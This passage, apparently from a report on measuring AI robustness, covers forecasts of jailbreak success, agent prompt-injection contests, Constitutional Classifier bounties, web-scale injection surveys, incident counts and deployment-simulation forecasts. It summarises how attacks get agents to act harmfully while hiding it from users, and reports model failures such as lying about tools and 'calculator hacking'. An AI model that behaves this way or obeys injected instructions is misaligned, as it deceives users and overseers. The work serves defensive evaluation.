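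Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The worst of 10,000 requests should then have a p of about 10^−2.67, or 0.2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−1.78, or 1.7 percent, even though the test itself might never have produced a harmful output.

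Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous substances. They fitted the line to 100, 500 or 1,000 of them and predicted the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the base versions of both. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a normal distribution fitted to all the scores. The new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the normal distribution.

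They also predicted the chance of at least one harmful output when a model answers n requests once each. This is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that the answer to request i is harmful. Forecasts made from 1,000 requests and checked at up to 500,000 were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed from the model without sampling. A smaller experiment sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. Its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were much higher than in the other experiments, and the forecasts were still off by 17 percentage points on average.

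When p is tiny, estimating it by direct sampling takes a very large number of samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that number with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model to make harmful responses more common, sample from the copy, and weight each response by how much less likely the original model is to write it. A harmful response that the copy is 1,000 times as likely to write counts as one thousandth of a success. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples and can measure probabilities near 1 in 10,000 with 500 of them, but it requires access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording can change p by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording can be far off for another. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead changes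 the model, fine-tuning it so that forecasts of its highest risk scores become more accurate.

### Goals that never fall

Under a beta distribution, no goal has a per-attempt success probability p of exactly zero, so the forecast always approaches 100 percent as the number of attempts grows. In real systems, p may be zero for some goals, for instance because a filter blocks every version of a request.

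Suppose 60 percent of goals are impossible and the per-try success probabilities of the rest follow a beta distribution with α = 1.35 and β = 52.65. The best-of-K rate is 1.0 percent at one try and 30.5 percent at 100, the same as in the earlier example. Between 1 and 100 tries, the two curves differ by at most about 1.3 percentage points, or two goals in a benchmark of 159. At 10,000 tries, the rate is 40 percent, compared with 71 percent in the earlier example.

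Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share π of impossible goals to the model, which makes the rate level off at 1 − π. Estimating π is difficult because no number of failures proves that p is zero. After 10,000 failed attempts at a goal, p could still be 0.03 percent. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, Olmo-3-7B never gave a harmful answer to 82 percent of the requests. Testers who cannot tell whether p is zero or just very small should publish the forecasts with and without π, which in this example means a range from 40 to 71 percent.

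### Judge errors that grow with K

A judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts. Even if it wrongly marks only one in 10,000 failed responses as a success, and these errors are independent, 63 percent of impossible goals will appear to have been achieved within 10,000 attempts. A distribution fitted to these verdicts therefore reflects the judge's errors as well as the model's robustness.

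Biroli's experiments show how large the effect can be. The main judge flagged 4.4 percent of responses and a stricter one flagged 0.3 percent. In a blind review, people found 14 percent of the responses flagged by the main judge harmful, compared with 79 percent of those flagged by the stricter judge. The forecasting method worked with either judge, but an accurate forecast of a bad judge's verdicts is of little use for estimating harm. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar gap for unmodified requests sent many times. A check for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100 percent, and a language model judge gave 50 percent.

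Success labels become less reliable as attempts increase and only the hard goals remain. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this in programming tasks, where models solved the easy problems within a few attempts and the remaining hard ones were more likely to produce false positives. The goals that matter most to the forecast at large K therefore have the least reliable labels.

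### Tries that are not independent

All of these methods assume that a goal's p stays the same from one try to the next. If an attacker learns from failures, p rises, and a forecast based on early tries will be too low. Kazdan and colleagues exclude adaptive jailbreaks from their method for this reason, Biroli excludes attacks that refine a prompt step by step, and Jones and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt.

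Testers can check their logs for signs that the attacker is learning from earlier tries. If tries are independent, the share of remaining goals that the attacker achieves on the next try should shrink, apart from noise, because the easiest goals are achieved first. If the share grows, the attacker is learning and the formulas don't apply. A shrinking share doesn't rule out learning, since the loss of easy goals can outweigh the attacker's improvement.

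Attempts can also be too similar. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that one of their attacks had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with its randomness switched off. The 100 responses were in effect one attempt, so any extrapolation from them would have been meaningless. After they turned the randomness on, nearly all the responses were distinct. They recommend counting the distinct responses to each goal.

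Many requests to a deployed system are harmless, and the attacks among them may have different goals, so a million requests are not a million tries at one goal. Feng and colleagues adjust for harmless traffic by multiplying the number of requests by the share that are harmful. If one request in 1,000 is an attack and all the attacks have the same goal, a million requests amount to about 1,000 tries. If the attacks are spread evenly over 100 goals, each goal gets about ten.

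Blocking accounts further limits the number of tries. Suppose a provider detects 5 percent of failed attacks and closes the account each time. An attacker whose tries each succeed with probability 0.1 percent would almost certainly succeed within 10,000 unrestricted tries, but one account lasts for only about 20 tries and gives a 2 percent chance of success. With 50 accounts, the chance rises to 63 percent, the same as for 1,000 unrestricted tries. Blocking leaves each try's chance of success unchanged, so a forecast for this system needs an estimate of how many accounts an attacker can open.

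## Collecting outcomes from competitions, incidents and deployed systems

A forecast for a deployed system depends on the number, skill and persistence of its attackers. Laboratory tests cannot provide this information, so testers use competitions, trials on commercial products, attacks that defenders have caught and records of harm. The table lists these sources from the most controlled to the least. Sources further down have more realistic attackers but less complete data.

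| Source | What it counts | Denominator | Who chooses to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitions and bounties | Successes that the organisers' judge accepts | Attempts, sessions, hours or participants | Volunteers who want a prize |
| Tests on commercial products | Failures visible from outside the product | The researchers' own attempts | Researchers |
| Attacks caught in use | Attacks that a filter or a person noticed | Usually unknown | Real attackers |
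| Surveys of the web | Pages containing a known pattern of attack | Pages scanned | Website owners, their users and outsiders |
| Incident databases | Reported cases of harm | None | Real attackers, filtered by whoever reports |

### Two contests with different denominators

Gray Swan, the company whose injection tests of GPT-6 Astra came up earlier, runs public contests in which people attack AI agents for money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one from March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, across 22 models and 44 simulated settings, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that allowed only indirect injections, with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios.

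Both contests produced two plausible success rates, and the two papers chose differently between them.

| | 2025 contest | 2026 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Rate with a smaller denominator | 12.7% of user sessions | 12.8% of submissions |
| Rate the paper uses | Per session | Per attempt |

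The overall per-attempt attack success rates in the 2025 and 2026 contests are nearly equal. Comparing the 12.7 percent figure from 2025 with the 2026 per-attempt rates, which range from 0.5 to 8.5 percent, would make it seem that agents had become much safer. The near-equal totals don't rule out progress, because the models and tasks had changed and the second contest was harder to win.

In the 2026 contest, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, its final answer also hid this from the user. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 percent. It carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and about 53 percent of those also passed the check on the final answer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5 percent. Only 23.7 percent of its harmful actions passed that check, which implies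 that it carried out the action in roughly 2 percent of attempts. Attacks therefore succeeded about 17 times as often against Gemini as against Opus by the contest's criterion, but only about eight times as often if the harmful action alone counts. The second comparison is more relevant to a company that reviews its agents' actions in a log rather than relying on what the agents report.

The denominator also contains attempts that nobody judged. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for a verdict. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts, and the published rate counts the rest as failures, which most of them probably were.

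### Volunteers choose their targets

The participants in a contest are not a random sample of attackers, and they do not spread their effort evenly. To reduce this problem, Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and listed the models in a different random order for each participant. Most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate.

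Participants could still choose which scenarios to attack, and this alone can create a gap in overall success rates between equally robust models. Suppose attacks on either of two models succeed 10 percent of the time in an easy scenario and 1 percent in a hard one. If participants spend 80 percent of their attempts on the easy scenario with the first model and 20 percent with the second, the overall rates are 8.2 and 2.8 percent. Averaging the two scenarios with equal weight gives 5.5 percent for both models. Readers can make this correction if organisers publish results by scenario.

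In the 2026 contest, attacks succeeded in 4.82 percent of attempts on agents that call tools, 3.13 percent on agents that operate a computer through its screen and 2.51 percent on coding agents. Three models could not process images, so they were not tested in the computer scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an attack success rate of 16.2 percent in the computer scenarios, nearly double its rate in the tool-calling scenarios.

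The 95 percent interval for tool use runs from 4.68 to 4.96 percent. That width would be correct for about 90,000 independent attempts, but the attempts are not independent because participants reuse attacks that work. One participant produced the largest family of near-identical attacks, which contained 63 successes across 21 scenarios and nine models. Without that participant, several models might have looked safer. Resampling whole participants, with all their attempts, would give a wider and more accurate interval.

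Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom know this much. But the rates are averages over novices and experts, and an expert could do better than the average, so they are better read as this group's results under conditions that favored the attacker.

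The contest results can also be used to check whether buyers could treat a model's capability as a crude substitute for a robustness score. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was −0.31. With so few models, that is too weak to distinguish from zero.

### Reusing the winning attacks

After a contest, organisers can replay the successful attacks on other models, so that every model faces the same attacks and the number of attempts is known. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks this way, and the success rate ranged from 2.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53 percent on Qwen3 VL 235B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the contest, had a rate of 45 percent, and two other models did worse.

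These rates depend heavily on which models the attacks had already beaten. The 44 attacks in the collection that had beaten Opus succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same asymmetry in the 2025 contest. A collection taken mostly from weak models will therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable, even if the strong model's own weaknesses are common enough for participants to find. The 2026 collection is skewed in this way because it includes up to nine attacks per model and scenario, and weak models supplied more of them.

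Winning attacks also succeed less often when repeated on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, the success rate on a second run was at least 50 percent, but some attacks that had worked the first time failed. One would expect this from selection, because the collection includes only successful attempts. An attack that works 5 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. Testers who need an attack's true success probability have to run it several more times after choosing it.

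Replays help estimate what an attacker with a library of old attacks can do. The 2025 organisers selected 4,700 attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some not in the contest. One attack per scenario broke 20 to 60 percent of the scenarios, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 attacks, most models had failed in nearly all scenarios.

### 4.4 percent of prompts and four of 339 people

Anthropic has published an automated score and the results of a public challenge for the same kind of defence, Constitutional Classifiers, which are models that check a language model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded 86 percent of the time on an unguarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.4 percent on a guarded one.

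The public challenge ran from February 3 to 10, 2025. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on all eight without substantial changes.

| | Automated test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10,000 generated prompts | 339 participants |
| Effort | One pass through the prompts | Over 300,000 chats, about 3,700 hours |
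| Result | 4.4% of prompts succeeded | Four participants answered all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |

The automated score neither predicted nor contradicted this outcome, because it measures the share of prompts that succeed, while the challenge tested whether anyone could find a method that works for a whole set of questions. Four of the 339 participants is 1.2 percent, but that isn't a success rate per attacker. Exactly 339 people passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out those who tried and failed there.

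Nobody completed all eight questions in the first five days, so the organisers of a five-day challenge would have reported that the defence held. The four successes came on days six and seven, after Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on day three.

An earlier bounty had found no universal jailbreak. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, based on usage logs, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The prototype was stricter than the later version and refused many harmless requests, which could explain its better result. Luck could also explain it. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random, on average once every 3,700 hours, 4,720 hours of attacks would produce none about 28 percent of the time.

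Whether a bounty entry counts as a success also depends on which system is being scored. One entry seemed to be a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which let participants read a little more text after the classifier had flagged it. They did not count it against the classifiers, but it should count in a score for the whole product, since an attacker doesn't care which component failed.

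Anthropic points out that its challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate suspicious accounts and update its defences. However, a real attacker can take longer than a week and has no reason to reveal a success.

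### One discovery in 198,000 attempts

In later bounties, Anthropic reported discoveries per attempt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version of the defence | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
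|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The final version has the lowest rate, but one discovery is weak evidence. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 discoveries on average and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The bounties also differed in prizes and questions, and the classifiers guarded different Claude models.

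These figures measure how often people find a working method, not how often attacks succeed once they have one. Most of the attempts in the denominator were steps in that search. Once somebody has a method that works, others can copy it and may succeed on most questions at the first try. The formula for independent tries, 1 − (1 − p)^K, with p = 1/198,000, might describe the wait for the first discovery, but it would be badly wrong after that.

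A bounty's results also reflect only the abilities of the people who enter it. In more than half a million attempts, participants found no attack that made the two-stage version answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that a few experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. For a score meant to cover expert attackers, the experts' result counts for more than the bounty's low success rate.

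### Altered traffic signs and four cars

Researchers who test a commercial product choose their own attacks and know how many they tried, but they cannot see inside the product. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of three published attacks on commercial cars that read road signs. The attacks use printed stickers to hide a sign from the car's camera. In the original papers, signs designed on one academic model fooled other academic models 51.6 percent of the time on average.

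Wang and colleagues drove four popular 2023 and 2024 car models past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs. Not every car recognises both signs, so there were five pairs of car and sign. They tested each pair with three attacks, each designed separately on two academic models, and drove each of the 30 combinations three times. The attack succeeded on every drive in two combinations and on none in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.67 percent.

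The low average over four car models understates the risk to owners of one of them. Two of the six attacks worked every time against stop sign recognition on that car, and no attack worked on any other combination of car and sign.

The academic results did not predict how the attacks would rank against the cars either. The attack with the highest published rate on unfamiliar models, 89.8 percent, failed against every car, including on every drive past the stop sign in the vulnerable car. The attack with the lowest rate, 18.9 percent, produced one of the two successes. Poor reproduction is unlikely to explain this. None of the original code was public, but the rebuilt attacks matched or exceeded their published rates on the academic models they were designed for, except for one that fell 3 points short.

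Part of the difference comes from how success is defined. Academic papers usually score single video frames, or short stretches of road, and average them. Wang and colleagues scored whole drives by whether the car displayed the sign when the driver needed it. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for just one second, even if it then disappeared for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90 percent chance of working at each, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). Memory helps an attack that makes a car detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough.

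When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for memory, some success rates between about 50 and 90 percent fell to 6.6 percent or less, even for attackers with full access to the model. Memory cannot explain the whole pattern in the cars, because the only car without it resisted all six attacks and the car that failed had it. The cars' unknown recognition models probably also matter.

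The tests also took place only on sunny afternoons, in an empty rooftop car park, at 5 mph. The paper estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales of five candidate brands, although the test covered one model from each of four. The estimate would hold only if every model of a brand used the same system.

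### Cloud services that label photographs

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) make a similar comparison for image classifiers in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. They used their own models to alter photographs, then sent the altered versions to commercial services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They tried 180 combinations of model, training method and attack, each on 200 photographs. In the main analysis of everyday objects, Google's service mislabelled an average of 23.2 percent of the altered photographs, Baidu's 19.3 percent, Amazon's 7.1 percent and Alibaba's 6.4 percent.

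The averages describe an attacker who picks a combination at random. They are also hard to compare between services, because each service returns several labels with confidence values, and researchers have to decide which labels count. Mao and colleagues listed the acceptable labels by hand and ignored labels with a confidence below 50 percent at Google and Amazon and below 10 percent at the other two. With a higher threshold, the correct label is more likely to be excluded, and the attack is then counted as successful. The definition of success also doesn't exclude photographs that a service would have mislabelled without any attack. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these results.

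They then checked six conclusions from laboratory studies about which attacks carry over best to unfamiliar models. On the commercial services, one held up, two held up in part and three did not, including the conclusion that simpler models are better for preparing attacks. A tester who had used laboratory results to choose the strongest attack for a commercial service might well have chosen a weaker one, and so overestimated the service's robustness.

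### Phishing pages that a detector was unsure about

Records of real attacks leave no doubt that the attackers are realistic. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, and found no cases caused by adversarial examples of the kind researchers study. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords.

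In July 2022 the detector passed about 9,000 phishing samples to human experts because it was uncertain about them. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* includes screenshots of 100 evasive pages from the study. The ones the researchers examined closely used tricks known for decades and showed no sign that anyone had calculated a gradient.

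This is good evidence about how attackers work but almost none about how often they succeed. The 9,000 are samples near the detector's decision boundary, so the experts never saw pages that the detector confidently accepted as harmless, which would be the most successful attacks. The figure also comes without the number of phishing pages that the detector blocked that month, so the detector could have had trouble with half of all attacks or with one in a thousand.

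*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, a later study by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, has the opposite selection effect. It analysed emails that had passed every security filter at five companies over ten months and that recipients had then recognised and reported. Emails that also deceived their readers are missing from the sample because nobody reported them.

Apruzzese and colleagues give two further reasons why scores for a single model may predict real outcomes poorly. The first is that a model may be only one part of a system's defences. At Facebook, spam has to get past several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques, and few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful, so a weak model there may do little harm. The second is that the number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing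 detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise, which a query count doesn't measure.

### Prompt injections on the live web

Surveys of the web do have a denominator, the number of pages scanned. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public web archive. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, then checked the matches because many came from articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million.

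The right unit to count depends on the question. One template appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts, so it probably reflects two decisions to use it. Another appeared 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts. The second is far more widespread, but counting pages would rank it below the first.

Many of the people behind these instructions are not attackers in the usual sense. Site operators wrote 80.6 percent of the injections in the Common Crawl data, and ordinary users, for instance in comments, wrote 1.8 percent. In a slightly larger collection that includes two other sources, about 4,000 injections tried to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 tried to detect AI visitors, and about 1,500 tried to manipulate reputations. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often criminals target a vendor's agent.

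Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections work. They selected 100 distinct injections at random and gave the pages containing them, in four formats, to 13 models to summarise, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6 percent. The rate was 3.9 percent when the models received plain text, in which hidden instructions look like ordinary content, and 0.2 percent when they received the full response from the server. But 25.8 percent of the full-response runs ended in errors, mostly because the page was too long for the model, so the injection had no chance to succeed in those runs.

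Multiplying the study's exposure rate by its success rate gives a rough estimate of how often an agent would follow an injection. An agent that read pages at random would encounter an injection on about eight pages in a million and follow 1.6 percent of them, or about one for every eight million pages read. A complete estimate needs both rates, but this low result is not reassuring, because agents don't read at random and the survey found more injections on job and shopping sites, where agents are likely to work. The replay gave rare and common injections equal weight, and its task was writing summaries, with no tools to misuse. The scan also missed injections in unfamiliar wording, in most other languages, behind logins, or on pages that show them only to AI visitors.

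Google also scanned Common Crawl, using phrase matching, classification by its Gemini model and human review. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, most of them crude. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found a similar mix of harmless and malicious cases.

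Google found 32 percent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Its report gives neither the number of cases nor the size of the two snapshots. Common Crawl's monthly snapshots range from two to three billion pages, so a larger snapshot could account for some or all of the rise if Google did not adjust for it. Repeated scans also recount old injections. In Khodayari and colleagues' survey, 65.8 percent of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. To measure new activity, researchers have to count the pages that gained an injection between two scans.

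### Why incidents can double while attacks succeed less often

The AI Incident Database added 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to the AI Index, Stanford University's annual report on the field. This 55 percent rise is weak evidence about robustness because the database covers every kind of harm from AI, including accidents and deliberate misuse of systems that worked as designed. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is more relevant. However, its case studies mix real incidents with demonstrations by researchers, and its editors choose them to illustrate methods of attack, not to measure how common each method is.

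Even a database restricted to real attacks would record only successes that somebody noticed and reported. The number of incidents is roughly

recorded incidents = attacks × success rate × share of successes recorded.

Incident databases record successful attacks but not failed ones, so they can't be used alone to calculate an attack success rate. Some successful attacks may also be missing, because victims may not know they were attacked or may prefer not to report it. The number of attacks depends on how many people use the systems and how much there is to steal.

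The figures below are invented. The first row shows a year with 20 recorded incidents, and each of the other three shows a different way that number could double to 40 the following year.

| | Attacks | Success rate | Successes | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 | 0.2% | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Second year: four times as many attacks | 400,000 | 0.1% | 400 | 10% | 40 |
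| Second year: better reporting | 100,000 | 0.2% | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Second year: weaker systems | 100,000 | 0.4% | 400 | 10% | 40 |

The systems become twice as robust per attack in the first account of the second year, and half as robust in the last. The incident count alone is therefore not evidence for or against a score that predicted the success rate would halve, although a developer could cite the 40 incidents as consistent with that prediction and a critic could cite them as a refutation. Harm still increases in the first account, since successful attacks double from 200 to 400, and this may matter more to an insurer or a regulator than the rate.

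Two independent databases can help estimate the share of successful attacks that go unrecorded. Suppose one lists 60 attacks, another lists 50, and 15 appear in both. The second database contains 15 of the 60 attacks in the first, or a quarter. If it also contains a quarter of all successful attacks, there were about 50/0.25, or 200, of which the two databases together list 95. The method assumes that appearing in one database doesn't make an attack more likely to appear in the other. In practice, both editors read the same news, so the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too low. The method also misses successes that nobody discovered and doesn't give the number of failed attacks. To count these, developers need logs of attempts, such as production chat data.

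If a score means that something cannot happen, a single incident can still refute it, even when the number of attempted attacks is unknown. If a vendor certifies that no email can make its agent send a payment without approval, one verified payment disproves the claim, however many attacks failed. The vendor and the investigators have to confirm that the affected system was the certified version and had the stated safeguards switched on. Public incident reports often lack these details, so investigators should save the system's version, settings and complete log before anyone repairs the system.

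## Comparing predicted and observed rates

Production logs include the failed attempts that incident databases lack, so developers can use the logs to compare predicted and observed failure rates. But the prediction has to be a failure rate in deployment, and most benchmark scores are not. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 (79 percent) rely mainly or entirely on the share of outputs that pass or fail. They criticise benchmark developers for treating these shares as probabilities of unsafe behaviour, typically without confidence intervals. A model that fails on 5 percent of a benchmark's prompts does not have a 5 percent chance of failing on a user's next message, because the benchmark's designers chose the prompts.

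Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each type of request by how often that type occurs in real conversations. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2 percent of requests about self-harm and 4.9 percent of hateful or toxic ones. In a public collection of chatbot conversations, 0.05 percent of queries concerned self-harm and 0.14 percent were hateful or toxic. Multiplying these rates gives 1.1 and 6.9 failures per 100,000 queries, so a twofold gap on the benchmark becomes a predicted sixfold gap in use. This is a better forecast, but it assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's, and only a comparison with production data can test that.

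### Choosing a measure of agreement

Rank correlation is enough for choosing between systems, but deciding whether one is safe enough depends on the rate itself. The difference between the predicted and observed percentages is a misleading measure of error when failures are rare. The table shows four forecasts for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). "Calculator hacking" means using a web browsing tool to do arithmetic while pretending to search.

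| Failure | Predicted per 100,000 responses | Observed per 100,000 | Difference in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 0.195 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 0.034 | 21 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 0.009 | 1.04 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.003 | 3.5 |

The extremism forecast has the smallest error of the four in percentage points, although the true rate was 3.5 times as high as predicted. The error in the forecast for lying about tools is three times as large, although that forecast was almost exact in relative terms. Percentage error penalizes overestimates more than underestimates by the same factor. The calculator hacking forecast was 95 percent too low, but an overestimate by the same factor would have been about 1,970 percent too high.

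Williams and colleagues divide the larger of the predicted and observed rates by the smaller, so a forecast of half the observed rate and a forecast of twice the observed rate both have an error of 2. To avoid dividing by zero, they estimate each rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of failures among N responses. Ratios are still unreliable for very small counts. For example, if each rate comes from 100,000 responses, zero failures in one set and three in the other give a ratio of 7, which could easily be due to chance.

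Ratios can also hide large errors when attacks usually succeed. If a score predicts an attack success rate of 90 percent and testers observe 99 percent, the ratio is only 1.1, but the system resists one attack in 100 instead of one in ten. Testers should calculate the ratio for the rarer outcome.

To check many forecasts at once, testers can plot the logarithm of the observed rate against the logarithm of the predicted rate and fit a line. A slope of 1 means the two rates are proportional, but not necessarily equal. If every forecast is ten times too low, the slope and the correlation are both still 1, so testers also need the average ratio of observed to predicted rates.

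A likelihood-based score measures how surprising the observed count is under the forecast. For a predicted rate p and K failures among N responses, the binomial loss is

−[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)].

A lower loss is better, and on average the true rate gives the lowest loss. Suppose a developer observes 20 failures in 100,000 responses. Forecasts of 10 and 40 failures are both off by a factor of two, but compared with a forecast of exactly 20, the observed count is about 48 times less likely under the forecast of 10 and about 460 times less likely under the forecast of 40. With only two observed failures and forecasts of one and four, these factors would be about 1.5 and 1.8. The loss therefore accounts for sampling noise, while the ratio of forecast to observed failures does not.

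The example also shows that the loss penalises overestimates more than underestimates of the same ratio, although underestimates are usually more dangerous for people who rely on a safety forecast. The loss also gives common failures more weight, so a twofold error adds 30 times as much to the loss for a failure seen 300 times as for one seen ten times. Neither property makes the score wrong, but testers should publish the individual forecasts alongside the total.

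### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues made their forecasts with a method called deployment simulation. They take recent conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. A grading model checks each response for 20 kinds of failure, and the share of responses it flags is the forecast. After the release, they run the same grader on real traffic to get the observed rate. Grading errors can affect both rates alike, so agreement doesn't show that the grader is right.

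The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. Across three releases and 20 kinds of failure, the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and observed rates was 0.91.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others and any forecast that roughly reflects this will correlate well. The simplest alternative forecast is that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. The table compares the two forecasts for GPT-5.4. All figures outside the last row were calculated from the rates printed in the paper.

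| Measure | Simulation | Rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Correlation of logarithms | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Slope on logarithmic axes | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Observed rate divided by forecast (geometric mean) | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Median ratio error | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean ratio error | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Largest ratio error | 21 | 5.1 |
| Kinds of failure with the lower binomial loss | 11 | 9 |

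The simulation was no better overall than assuming the old rates would not change, but single categories strongly affect this comparison. Without calculator hacking, the mean ratio errors would be 1.6 for the simulation and 2.0 for the old rates. The simulation also had a higher total loss than the old rates, but its loss would be lower without fabricated facts. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would have a lower average loss than the old rates, but report that the data do not support this (p = 0.66).

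They argue that the simulation is most useful when rates change. The rates of eleven kinds of failure rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 with GPT-5.4, and the simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change for eight of them. This comparison favours the simulation because it includes only cases where a forecast of no change is off by a factor of at least 1.5, and nobody knows before a release which cases those will be.

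The evidence on the direction of change is stronger. For changes of at least 1.5 times, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84 percent of the time. Williams and colleagues also compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a conventional benchmark of real prompts that had previously caused failures. Where both methods applied, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the benchmark in seven. Three of the benchmark's six errors concerned extremism, on which it had recorded no failures for any model and so could not predict a change. The benchmark also predicted levels poorly. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the benchmark's prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the benchmark forecast 0.7 failures per 100,000 responses, but the observed rate was 11.4.

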